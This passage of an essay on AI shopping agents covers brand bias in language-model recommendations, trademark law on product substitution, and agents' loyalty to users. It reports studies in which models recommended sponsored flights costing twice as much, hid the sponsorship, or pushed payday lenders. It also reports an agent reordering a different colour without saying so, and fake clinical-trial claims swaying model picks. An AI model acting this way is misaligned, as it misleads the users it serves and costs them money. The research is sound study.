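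Sevastianova would therefore make brands visible by default. A voice assistant, for instance, would keep announcing brands until the user stopped it, instead of offering one or two. Users who don't care which brand of spaghetti they get could turn this off. Users could also ask for "something like" a named brand and be told about its competitors, as long as the answer caused no confusion. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from designing interfaces that materially distort free and informed choices, but Sevastianova finds it too broad to guarantee that shoppers see a range of brands.

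This argument is more convincing for clothes than for water filters. People express something about themselves through what they wear, but comparing twelve filter brands is a chore they wanted to avoid, and delegating it is also a choice. The argument also supports duties on platforms more clearly than strong rights for trademark owners. Sevastianova draws on the legal scholar Laura Heymann, who defends the rules against confusion because they keep information reliable. But Heymann would abolish protection against dilution, so that people can decide for themselves what a famous name means.

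### Goods bought for the brand

In some purchases, the buyer mainly wants the brand. Someone who asks for a Red Sox cap will not be happy with a plain cap made from the same cloth. The imagined AI would have to consider trademarks here because its user cares about them. Farley accepts that such goods exist but argues that people no longer need trademarks to find them.

Search costs can't explain all of the legal protection for status goods, because post-sale confusion can count even when buyers know what they are getting, as with the copied clock in *Mastercrafters*. Grynberg thinks judges might continue to protect these goods in a world of perfect shopping agents, but would need a justification that didn't depend on confusion. Some of a brand's value may also come from the user's belief in it. Grynberg notes that strong marks can have a placebo effect, which would be lost if an agent replaced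 a familiar painkiller with a chemically identical one.

For most household goods, such as filters, cables or moisturizers, Grynberg and Farley's arguments imply that an agent with good product information should give the brand name little weight. Three experiments from 2026 can be used to test that prediction.

### Equal products, different names

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave language models lists of ten skincare products and asked them to recommend one. Each list contained one real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine invented ones. The researchers had checked that the models didn't recognize the invented names. All ten products had the same price, ingredients, number of reviews and rating, so a model that ignored names would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time.

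GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese. The result also held in a smaller test with USB-C cables, where the real brand was Anker, and AA batteries, where it was Duracell.

Chu and Hou then paired one real brand with one invented brand and varied their quality. When the invented brand was clearly better, the models chose the real one in fewer than 5% of trials. The invented brand often won with smaller advantages too. They estimate that it would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. The exact figures are uncertain because Chu and Hou interpolated them between the results for equal products and those for the smallest advantage tested.

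These figures are also averages over models that behaved very differently. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and only 22% with Claude. As the rating advantage grew, its share with Claude levelled off at 42.5%, short of a majority.

In a further set of trials, brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in the models' rankings, while price, rating and number of reviews together explained 82.4%. The 1.2% understates the importance of names, because the experimenters included plainly good and plainly bad products, which reduced the share of variation that brand could explain. The name mattered a great deal among products of medium quality, where the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of 10 and the invented brands 5.62. Shoppers often choose among similar, reasonably good products like these.

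These results suggest that, in the running example, Tarnwick's fame would not protect it against a large discount. If the models recognize Tarnwick but not Tarnwich, an agent like these would choose Tarnwick at the same price and rating. But Tarnwich is $12 cheaper, a 40% discount, and at that price agents would probably choose an unknown brand with equal ratings in most comparisons.

### One page under several names

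A list of identical products is convenient for testing but unrealistic. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) used real product pages instead. For each of 24 questions that Italian shoppers might ask about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, or sport, they gave a model five pages from different companies and asked it to rank them. They kept four pages the same and changed only the brand and product names on the fifth.

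They ran 38,400 rankings with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek V3.2, all without web search. On average, the page ranked 3.21 out of 5 under its own names and 3.65 under invented ones. The table shows how much each change was worth:

| Comparison | Places gained |
|---|---|
| Real brand and product over invented brand and product | 0.44 |
| Real brand with an invented product over invented brand and product | 0.30 |
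| Another, lesser-known real brand over an invented brand | 0.19 |
| A better-known real brand over a lesser-known one | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Rewritten text over the original text, with the same facts | 0.02 (not significant) |

An advantage of less than half a place is much smaller than the one in Chu and Hou's first test, where the familiar brand won every time. The results are compatible because the five pages described products with real differences, which gave the models other grounds for ranking them. Both experiments suggest that a familiar name matters most when the products are otherwise similar.

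More surprisingly, the fourth row shows that the models didn't rank the page significantly higher under the better-known brands' names, even though those brands attracted at least four times as many Google searches as the lesser-known ones. The page did benefit from having a real brand's name. This affects how to interpret Chu and Hou's lists, where the alternatives to the real brand were all unknown. Chu and Hou argue that the models were not simply avoiding unknown names, because a small advantage could overcome the preference and because Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. But a mild bias against unknown names would explain just as well why a small advantage was enough, and Monaco and colleagues' results make it more likely that such a bias explains part of the effect.

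The models might have recognized the altered pages from their wording. When Monaco and colleagues removed the names and asked whose page it was, the models guessed correctly 38% of the time. However, the real brand had no larger effect on the pages the models recognized more often.

Monaco and colleagues also collected 19,200 ordinary answers to shopping questions. The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, and web search made no clear difference to this advantage. One reason may be that models sometimes put familiar brands into their search queries before they have seen any results. In travel, GPT's first search already contained 45% of the most popular brands it went on to mention, but only 7% of the least popular. Popularity mattered somewhat less when the question briefly described the buyer, for example as someone who wanted to spend as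 little as possible. These answers alone can't show bias, since popular brands may be popular because they are good. The page experiment avoids that problem by keeping the product the same.

### The brand a model names and the brand it picks

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether models recommend the brand they name first, as they would if they simply repeated the most famous name. The study covered 102 models and 42 kinds of product or service. Parikh asked each model to name a brand and, in a separate conversation, to recommend one and then say which it would pick.

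In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand the models named most often was different from the one they picked most often. They usually named Nike as a running shoe, for example, but picked Brooks. They also picked Firefox over Chrome, Aldi over Walmart and Signal over WhatsApp. The brands they named were market leaders, while most of those they picked were smaller brands with a specialist following. Models from competing companies largely agreed on which brands to pick instead.

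Fame still helped a brand get onto the list. The brand a model had named appeared among its recommendations 83% of the time and usually came first when it did. But the model picked it in only 37% of those cases, not much more than the 30% expected from a random choice off the list. This may explain why Monaco and colleagues found that popular brands get more mentions but that a more popular name didn't improve a page's rank.

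Parikh traced the change through the training of three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Even before they learned to answer questions, the models tended to complete a sentence of advice with a different brand from the one they gave as a well-known example. The larger shift came in preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers is better. This stage raised the probability of the new pick over the famous brand by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points respectively. However, the answers OLMo 3 7B generated changed only at a later stage.

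The preference data contained almost no brand recommendations. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for OLMo 3, the preferred answer recommended one of the new picks only three times. Parikh suspects that the models picked up general preferences from the AI systems that judged the answers. For Tulu, whose data GPT-4o judged, preference training moved the model's picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. This is only a rough check, because Parikh tested a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that judged the data.

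The questions were very short and the models saw no prices or reviews, so the results show what a model tends to suggest before it looks at any products. That tendency can matter because some models answer without searching. Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for all 42 questions and never used it. Other models search with a brand already chosen, as *AgenticShop* found when models wrote their queries around one.

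### Evidence of quality or mere familiarity

Choosing CeraVe over nine unknown moisturizers with identical specifications is reasonable. A listing doesn't show whether a cream irritates skin, whether the seller honours refunds or whether the reviews are real. A model trained on years of comments about CeraVe has some information on these points, but none for the other nine. Most people would make the same choice for the same reason, so the result in all 670 trials doesn't prove that the models were biased.

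The experiments don't show that the models chose well, because none of them measured whether the favoured products worked better. Chu and Hou's "brand" includes everything a model learned about a name in training, from how often it appeared to what people said about it. To separate familiarity from reputation, researchers would need to compare brands that are equally familiar but differ in independently measured quality. If a model preferred a famous brand with a poor record to an obscure one with a good record, familiarity would be the better explanation.

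Parikh's results give some reason for suspicion. Preference training changed which shoes and browsers the models recommended, although the data contained almost no information about either. The training may have drawn out knowledge the models already had, since they partly associated the new picks with good advice before the training. But two models with the same knowledge could recommend different brands because different judges had graded their answers, and the user would have no way of knowing this.

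These findings suggest that Grynberg's thought experiment leaves out a practical limit. An agent can read every page on the web and still lack the information it needs, because nobody has published an honest test of the $18 filter. A familiar name then helps the agent for much the same reason it helps a person. Easier reading reduces the effort of searching but doesn't supply missing information. The prediction that names would lose their influence holds up best when listings contain clear and reliable differences.

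### What this means for new brands

A brand founded after a model was trained is, to that model, much like one that researchers invented. It starts with a small disadvantage on a detailed product page, and the model may never choose it over a known brand when the two products are otherwise equal. But a new company can compete on price, and in Chu and Hou's tests a modest discount was often enough. People stick with familiar brands out of habit, so a newcomer could find agents easier to win over than human shoppers.

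Good ratings and large numbers of reviews are harder to obtain, because they depend on earlier sales. Better writing doesn't make up for a lack of them, since Monaco and colleagues' rewritten pages gained almost nothing. Invented evidence works much better. An unknown brand beat the real brand in about 4% of direct comparisons, but in 73% after Chu and Hou gave it a made-up clinical trial. In lists of ten, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8% when one unknown brand made such claims, but recovered to 93.8% when all nine did. The models never recommended an honest newcomer in 1,414 trials where some of its rivals made false claims.

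The search step can also cancel a famous brand's advantage. In a small test, Chu and Hou used embeddings to choose which of the ten products the model would see. The real brand's description matched the query poorly and ranked 8.5 on average. When the search passed on only the top five and no brand made special claims, the model never saw the real brand. Commercial shops use more elaborate search engines, so the test shows only that a model's preference can't help a product the model never sees.

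### What a lookalike gains from a familiar name

The more weight agents give to familiar names, the more a seller can gain by imitating one. Grynberg's perfect shopper would judge the Tarnwich filter on its merits, so the similar name would not help. But a present-day agent that mistakes Tarnwich for Tarnwick might credit the filter with Tarnwick's reputation, even if the user never mentioned either brand.

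Monaco and colleagues' swaps give a rough idea of the benefit of using a known brand's name. The page ranked 0.24 places higher under the name of a better-known but unrelated company than under an invented name. The researchers note that this tactic seems to work and that it is impersonation. The benefit could be much larger when products are closely matched, since Chu and Hou's models always chose the real brand when everything else was equal.

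However, both experiments used exact brand names, so neither tested whether a near-copy such as Tarnwich inherits the advantage or the models treat it like any other unknown name. Researchers could test this by showing an agent the same listing three times, under the names Tarnwick, Tarnwich and an unrelated invented name. If the listing did no better as Tarnwich than under the unrelated name, the resemblance to Tarnwick would not have helped the seller.

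The same comparison could help a court decide whether the similar name caused a sale. At $18, the agent might have chosen Tarnwich under any name, in which case Tarnwick's maker lost the sale to a lower price. At $29, with equal ratings, Tarnwick's reputation is a more likely explanation. Even then, Tarnwick's maker would have trouble showing that a person was confused, because the user asked only for a good filter. The claim would be stronger if the agent told the user it had chosen Tarnwich because it was a trusted brand, and the user took that to mean Tarnwick.

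## When an agent may buy a substitute

A substitute is a different product that the agent buys or offers in place of the one the user named. A user who asks for a good water filter lets the agent choose the brand, but one who asks for Tarnwick may not. The agent then has to decide what to do if the shop has sold out of Tarnwick or stocks a similar filter for $12 less. Unlike a mistake, a substitution can be deliberate, because the agent may know that Tarnwich is another brand and buy it anyway. Whether that is good service depends on what the user meant by the name and whether anyone told them about the switch.

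### What a user means by a brand name

Someone who types "Tarnwick" could mean any of these:

- This brand only. Perhaps the jug's warranty requires the maker's own filters. The user would rather have nothing than another make.
- This brand if the terms are good. The user likes Tarnwick but would accept another filter if Tarnwick were sold out, late or much more expensive.
- This kind of product. "Tarnwick" is simply the user's word for a water filter.

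Most requests don't make clear which of these the user means. Bird & Bird think it plausible that people who leave brands out of a request don't care about them. It is less plausible that everyone who names a brand cares about it, since people often name a brand because it is the shortest way to describe what they want.

Research on shopping software only partly addresses the problem. *ShopSimulator* gives its agents a user profile that grades each brand. One shopper has a high preference for Yonex, a medium one for Li-Ning and a low one for Wilson, but even a "high" grade doesn't show whether the shopper would refuse all other brands. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses a scheme that sorts search results into exact matches, substitutes, complements and irrelevant items. A fleece is a substitute for a sweater, but wheat bread is irrelevant to a search for gluten-free bread because it fails a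 central requirement. Tarnwich could be a substitute or irrelevant, depending on how much the brand matters to the user.

### When "Lush" means any bath bomb

In de Amstalden and Schafer's example, a user tells an agent, "Buy some Lush for me". The agent can infer from the user's habits or from general usage that any bath bomb will do. A competitor can distort the data on general usage by planting fake posts.

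An agent may not be able to tell genuine data from planted data. A user's own orders and messages are harder for a competitor to fake, so the agent should give them more weight than general patterns of language.

Even honest data about other people is weak evidence of what one person wants. *From Trade Name to Generic* (1995) used responses from nearly 9,000 Americans to map where people say "coke" for any soft drink. Thousands of respondents did, especially in the southern half of the country, but "soda" and "pop" were more common. An agent that took "coke" to mean any soft drink everywhere in the country would often buy the wrong drink.

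A user can know that Coke is a brand and still be happy with a Pepsi, so the word's meaning doesn't settle what the user will accept. A trademark owner can lose its rights if the public comes to understand the name mainly as a type of product, but the agent's choice depends only on what its own user would accept. De Amstalden and Schafer add that when an agent treats a name as generic, it reinforces that usage and may undermine the owner's efforts to keep the name distinctive.

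### Pepsi for people who ordered Coke

American courts have long dealt with sellers who receive an order for one brand and supply another without telling the customer, a form of passing off. The Coca-Cola Company brought many of these cases, of which the most detailed appeal decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Coca-Cola Company v. Overland Inc* (1982).

The Topaz Lodge and Casino served Pepsi and no other cola. Over three years, Coca-Cola's investigators ordered "Coke" or "Coca-Cola" there 29 times, and staff brought another cola without comment 23 times. The appeals court upheld an order that barred the lodge from substituting another cola unless staff first told the customer and the customer agreed. Disclosure mattered because a glass of cola has no label, and a customer who hears nothing will assume that the order was filled as placed.

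The lodge pointed to its signs and menu notices, but the court held that staff must normally explain the switch aloud, and that the signs were not conspicuous enough to justify an exception. Lodge employees swore that customers used "Coke" to mean any cola. The court disregarded this because the employees were not qualified to testify about what customers were thinking. The lodge also argued that it could not make busy staff remember to explain every time. The court was not persuaded, because one bartender had told a customer that Seagrams Seven was unavailable and recommended Canadian Mist.

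Telling staff to disclose the substitution did not protect a seller either. In *Coca-Cola Company v. Dorris* (1970), an Arkansas restaurant owner had told his staff to explain that he served only his own Dorris House Cola. They failed to do so at least 24 times, and the federal trial court held him responsible. Some had repeated "Coke" when they took the order or had written it on the bill, and the court treated these as infringing uses of the mark.

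A trademark owner can have one claim over a seller's switching products without telling the buyer and another over a confusing product name. In the Tenth Circuit's *Coca-Cola Company v. Cahill* (1973), a retailer accused of serving another cola to people who asked for Coca-Cola had accepted a judgment against him. The appeals court upheld an order that stopped the drink's maker from calling it "Tacola". Tarnwick's maker could complain about a shop that fills Tarnwick orders with Tarnwich, and separately about the Tarnwich name.

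### Does the rule apply to the buyer's own agent?

The restaurants were sellers that chose the drink, served it and kept the money. An independent shopping agent instead spends the user's money on another company's goods. A friend who goes to the bar for a Coke and returns with a Pepsi may be annoying, but few people would call that trademark infringement.

De Amstalden and Schafer reach a similar result with sparkling water. A user asks for Perrier, and the agent takes this to mean any sparkling water and orders Highland Spring. De Amstalden and Schafer would treat the agent like a search engine that gives advice, so the order would not infringe Perrier's trademark. If the user really wanted Perrier, the dispute would be between the user and the company that provided the service, and possibly the merchant. They would give agents more freedom to substitute brands, but would also give users,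 not trademark owners, the right to be told about each substitution and the reason for it.

The cola cases support that duty to the user even if they don't support a claim by the trademark owner. According to the legal database Syfert, Multi Time Machine compared Amazon to the Topaz Lodge in the trial court. Multi Time Machine lost because Amazon had labelled every watch clearly. When an agent buys on its own, the user is in much the same position as the lodge's customers and depends on what the agent reports.

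A line in the agent's terms of service that allows it to buy "equivalent goods" is like the lodge's sign on the wall, and an order history that lists Tarnwich filters as "Tarnwick" is like the lodge's bill that says "Coke". An agent provider would have a weaker excuse than a restaurant for forgetting to tell the customer about a substitution, because its software can compare the brand requested with the brand ordered and show a notice whenever they differ.

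The lodge's staff could only guess what a stranger meant by "Coke", but an agent may have years of its user's orders, which are better evidence of what the user means. Those orders may still show only what the user bought when Tarnwick was in stock, not what the user would accept in its place.

If the shop offers Tarnwich and the agent accepts, the shop has disclosed the switch. Whether the agent's acceptance counts as the user's approval depends on whether the user authorised it to accept substitutes. The restaurant comparison is closest when one company both runs the agent and sells the substitute, as Amazon did with its search tool in the Lush case.

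### How pharmacists and grocers handle substitutes

When an American doctor prescribes a brand-name drug, state law generally allows the pharmacist to dispense a cheaper generic version, and some states require it. The doctor can prevent this by marking the prescription "dispense as written". Some states require the patient's consent. Pharmacists can make these switches routinely because the Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of drugs it considers equivalent. A shopping agent has no such list for most household goods. If a listing describes an $18 filter as "compatible with Tarnwick jugs", that is usually the seller's own claim.

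Grocery delivery services rely more on the customer. Instacart, for example, lets customers choose a replacement in advance or ask for a refund if an item is out of stock. These choices can vary within a single order. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents, the fictional user once marked ice cream cones "no replacement", asked for a refund on eggs, and gave no such instruction for bread. An agent that had learned only that this user accepts substitutes would wrongly allow a replacement for the cones.

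The timing of the customer's approval also matters. When Instacart launched inside ChatGPT, users could review the cart and pay there, and Instacart then handled the shopping as usual, according to eWeek's *OpenAI, Instacart Launch Full Grocery Shopping Inside ChatGPT*. A user who approves a cart is approving the items the app expects to find, so if one turns out to be out of stock, somebody has to decide afterward what to do.

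### What agents do when the product is missing

Ning and colleagues gave seven models 130 everyday requests that left out details, such as reordering a household item. Each model had a log of 3,051 events from the user's past and could send questions to a simulated user. In 13 of the tasks, the product or option that the user preferred was unavailable. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in these tasks as they did on average, so an empty shelf does prompt some of them to check. Others failed in different ways:

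- One agent looked for a ribeye steak that the user had bought before. It ran ten different searches and used up all 50 of its permitted steps, leaving the cart empty. The user would have accepted a New York strip.
- Another had to reorder a cream-coloured tumbler. It bought one in "Rose Quartz" and reported that it had reordered the tumbler, without mentioning the colour. The user would have accepted black.
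- A third left Mandarin Orange Chicken out of a weekly grocery order without looking for an alternative or asking. The user would have taken grilled chicken strips.

In each case, the user had a second choice that the agent could have learned by asking one question. *AcCoRD* (2026) simulates shopping tasks in which the user first wants something the shop doesn't have and turns to a second choice only after the agent fails to find it.

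Developers' instructions can push an agent towards or away from substitution. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a research prompt that forbids the agent to buy a product unless every listed feature suits the user. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) includes the instruction "you MUST lower your standards immediately" for an agent that is running out of steps. That may raise a score in a test with a step limit, but a real user has no reason to accept a substitute just because the agent has few steps left.

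### A procedure for substitutions

The following procedure is an original proposal, not a rule taken from a court, a statute or an agent provider.

1. Read the instruction. Decide whether the brand is a requirement, a preference or a name for the product type. Explicit words such as "only" or "or similar" come first, followed by the user's earlier answers about the same kind of product and then past orders. General data about how people use the name is not enough to justify a switch by itself.
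2. Check stock and identity. Confirm that the named product is really unavailable, including from other reliable sellers. Establish who makes the alternative and whether it fits.
3. Ask or decline. If the brand is a requirement, buy nothing else without the user's approval. If the agent can't tell whether it is a requirement, it should ask, and wait if nobody replies. If the brand is only a preference, stay within limits that the user has already set.
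4. Disclose every switch. Name both brands and the price difference, before payment where possible, and put the correct brand in the order history.
5. Record the reason. Keep the instruction, the stock result, the alternatives considered and any payment that the agent provider receives for the sale.

The second step is difficult. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* describes inventory management as "disastrously absent" from early plans for shopping through AI. Answer engines usually had data only on what a shop's website offered for sale, not on the stock planned for AI shoppers. An agent could therefore report a shortage that doesn't exist or promise a filter that the shop can't send.

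For the fourth step, a general request for permission is not enough. AARP reports that ChatGPT's agent mode asks before it makes a purchase, but a user who sees only "Buy water filters for $18?" can't tell from it that the brand has changed.

Suppose the shop has no Tarnwick filters, and Tarnwich makes one for $18 that fits the same jug. The right response depends on what the user has told the agent:

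| What the agent knows | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The user wrote "Tarnwick only, because of the warranty" | Look for Tarnwick at other sellers, report the result and buy no other brand |
| The user wrote "Tarnwick filters" and has ordered them six times | Ask whether to wait, look elsewhere or buy Tarnwich |
| The user said last month that any filter that fits will do | Buy Tarnwich within the agreed budget and say so |

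The second user's case is difficult because six orders could show loyalty to Tarnwick, or only that the jug came with a Tarnwick filter and the user kept clicking "buy again". A useful message would be: "Tarnwick is out of stock. Tarnwich, a different company, sells a filter for $18 and says it fits your jug. Should I buy it, wait or look elsewhere?"

A rough calculation shows when asking the user is worth the interruption. If an unwanted parcel costs the user $10 in time and trouble, and answering a message costs the equivalent of 50 cents, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the user would refuse the substitute is above 5%. The threshold would be far lower for food bought for someone with an allergy, because a wrong substitute could cause serious harm.

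### Too many questions, and too much loyalty to old brands

People delegate shopping to avoid thinking about it, and an agent that asks about every item gives the work back to them. Ning and colleagues' results show how easily this could happen. When they made Claude Sonnet 5 check for missing information and ask about it before starting, its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But the average number of questions rose from 0.24 to 1.37 per task, and fewer than half of its requests were for new information it needed from the user.

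Giving agents more of the user's history reduced unnecessary questions, but the agents became no better at noticing what the history didn't contain. As Qwen3.8-27B saw more of the history, the share of necessary details it asked for fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. It often considered asking, then found reasons to guess instead.

Standing permissions would probably help more. A user could say once that any brand of batteries is fine but the brand of coffee must never change, and the agent could then ask only about new kinds of purchases. It would still disclose each switch, but reading a line on the receipt takes far less effort than answering a question.

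Another objection is that sticking strictly to brand names protects established companies. Many people ask for Tarnwick because they have never heard of any other brand, and a shortage may be a newcomer's best chance to reach them. De Amstalden and Schafer want agents to have more flexibility partly because a rigid trademark system has social drawbacks.

This is a good reason to let agents suggest alternatives, which the procedure allows even when the brand is a requirement, but a weaker reason to let them buy one without the user's permission. Substitution by default is easier to justify where an independent body has found two products equivalent, as with generic drugs. If reliable tests of water filters were available, an agent could reasonably treat more requests for Tarnwick as preferences. Without such tests, doing so would make the user bear the risk of trying the newcomer's product.

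### Dupes

A dupe is a cheaper product that openly imitates a well-known one but, unlike a counterfeit, carries its own brand name. Someone who asks an agent for "a Tarnwick dupe" uses the brand name to describe a kind of product and rules out the brand itself. An agent that bought the $30 original would have misread the instruction.

It is hard to show that a buyer who asked for a substitute is confused about who made it. American law generally lets a seller say truthfully that its product copies another. A federal appeals court held this in *Smith v. Chanel* (1968), which concerned a perfume advertised as a duplicate of Chanel No. 5. European and British law give more protection to marks with a reputation. In *L'Oréal v Bellure* (2009), which concerned imitation perfumes, the Court of Justice held that a trader can take unfair advantage of such a mark without confusing anyone. The English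 Court of Appeal ruled against the supermarket Aldi on this ground in 2025, over a lemon cider whose packaging resembled that of Thatchers. An agent can therefore follow its user's instruction exactly and still buy a product that infringes a trademark.

Bird & Bird are concerned that a user who names the original brand could receive a dupe. If the agent knew the difference and didn't mention it, this is another silent switch. Bird & Bird think the brand owner's best recourse would almost certainly be against the websites that sell the dupes.

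They also point out that some companies now publish pages comparing their products with a rival's, because AI systems often draw on them when users ask for comparisons. These pages can break the rules on comparative advertising. An agent might tell its user that the $18 filter works as well as Tarnwick's when its only source is a page that Tarnwich's maker wrote. The explanation for a substitution should therefore include where the comparison came from.

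## Loyalty to the user and to the platform

Loyalty means choosing for the user's benefit even when the agent provider, the platform or a seller would gain from another choice. A shopping agent may recommend a Tarnwich filter because it is good value or because somebody earns more from the sale, and it can give the user the same explanation in either case. An agent can be disloyal even if it tells the two brands apart and discloses the switch.

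### Where interests divide

Commissions are the simplest source of conflict. Suppose Tarnwick's maker pays the agent provider 5% of each sale and Tarnwich's maker pays 20%. The provider then earns $1.50 on the $30 Tarnwick filter and $3.60 on the $18 Tarnwich filter. If the agent suggested the cheaper product, the user would have no reason to suspect a conflict. If both makers paid the same rate, the provider would earn more from the more expensive filter.

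Advertisers pay for attention as well as for completed sales. ChatGPT's advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). OpenAI states that advertisements don't influence the content of ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, the conflict of interest is limited to what appears beside the answer, but an agent that places orders has no separate space for advertisements.

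A platform that sells its own brands has a further reason to steer users towards particular products. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, uses Amazon as its example. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys from other companies' sites for customers while they stay in Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping. The feature gives customers more choice, but it also keeps them in the app and gives Amazon data on what they buy from competitors. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. Users therefore can't find out whether the agent favours Amazon, though the brief offers no evidence that it does.

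Shops can also influence an agent by setting the terms of its access. CMS's *AI shopping agents* reports that Walmart agreed to let people buy its goods inside ChatGPT and Gemini, while Amazon did not allow such sales. An agent provider that depends on a large shop's permission has a reason to please that shop, perhaps by not telling users that a rival is cheaper. Even a provider that resists this pressure can compare only the shops its agent can access. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, therefore says that lawmakers who want such agents to help consumers may need to remove legal and technical barriers to access, and must then make sure that the agents are loyal.

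### Who pays for the agent

How far these conflicts matter depends on who runs the agent and where its income comes from:

| | Run by the shop | Third party paid by sellers | Third party paid by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Profit on the goods, advertising | Commissions, advertising | Subscription fees |
| Likely bias | Own brands, advertisers, staying in the shop | Sellers that pay more | Features that keep the user subscribed |
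| What the user probably expects | Some favouritism | Independence, unless told otherwise | Independence |

A shop's own agent has the most visible conflict of interest. Few customers expect it to send them to a cheaper shop, but customers may still expect it to choose fairly among the goods in stock. A customer who asks for the best filter under $35 and gets the shop's own brand can't tell whether the agent chose it on merit.

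An agent funded by sellers' commissions looks more independent than it is. It can also be disloyal by omission, for instance by never listing Tarnwick because its maker pays no commission.

A company that funds its shopping agent through subscriptions has the least reason to favour a seller, but it could still take commissions. A subscription may also be a bad bargain for someone who buys little, because they could lose less to a biased free agent than they would pay for an unbiased one.

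### The duty of loyalty

The law already has rules for people who buy on someone else's behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of American common law that courts often follow, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. "Fiduciary" means the agent must put the principal's interests first.

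Section 8.01 of the Restatement requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Varsity Tutors' study guide *Bar Exam (Uniform) • Business Associations and Relationships* explains that Section 8.02 forbids the agent to take a material benefit from the position without the principal's consent. A human assistant who secretly accepted $3.60 from Tarnwich's maker for each order would breach this duty, even if the filters were excellent. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from. She is in breach even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision free of that conflict.

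A shopping agent doesn't owe this duty, because legally it isn't an agent. The Restatement's definition requires two persons who both agree to the relationship, and software can't agree to one. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

The law treats the company that provides the AI agent as a person, so the company could in principle be the user's legal agent. The user would have to show that the company agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control. The company would probably answer that it only supplied a tool. Ordinary consumer law doesn't supply the missing duty of loyalty. *Consumer Agents* observes that consumer law has traditionally expected the same conduct from those who help consumers as from those who sell to them.

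### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Experiments can show whether a language model favours the user when the company deploying it would prefer otherwise. The most detailed is *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a separate study from ScamWorld), which tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged the model to prioritise certain sponsoring airlines but didn't require it to. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a cheaper one. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700, according to *Just Ask for a Table*, a replication by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026).

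The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rates for some of the newest models tested were 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

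Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. Wealthier users can more easily afford to waste $700, but that doesn't make the sponsored flight a better choice for them.

To find out what influenced the choice, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission and fitted this formula:

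log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The number α measures how readily a model recommends the sponsor in general, β how much it responds to the cost to the user, and γ how much it responds to the company's earnings. Most models had a fairly high α and responded to the user's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission.

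Maier and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. This model, at least, followed a suggestion from the company that deployed it largely regardless of the commission, and did so more often when the user could pay. Anyone checking such an agent for disloyalty should therefore start with the company's instructions.

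#### When the user names another airline

A second experiment is closer to the Tarnwick example. The user asked to book with a named airline that was not a sponsor, and the model had information about a sponsored alternative. All the models brought up the alternative in some trials. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 90% of trials when it reasoned first.

An agent can mention another option without being disloyal, and a user who asked for Tarnwick might be glad to hear about an $18 filter. But these sponsored flights were much more expensive than the alternatives. When the models mentioned one, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. It was mostly weaker models that left out the price. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, so a check only for lies would have passed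 all of these answers.

The instructions made a larger difference when the product was harmful. When a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, every model but one recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials. The exception, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in 1% or fewer, although it had recommended the more expensive flight fairly often. Training a model to avoid harmful products evidently doesn't make it loyal in ordinary purchases, where the user only loses money.

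These were simulated bookings with models from 2025 and earlier, and the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves. The rates show what a company could get these models to do with a few sentences of instructions, not what any travel site or shopping service does.

### A short prompt against the sponsor

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53.0%.

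The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message:

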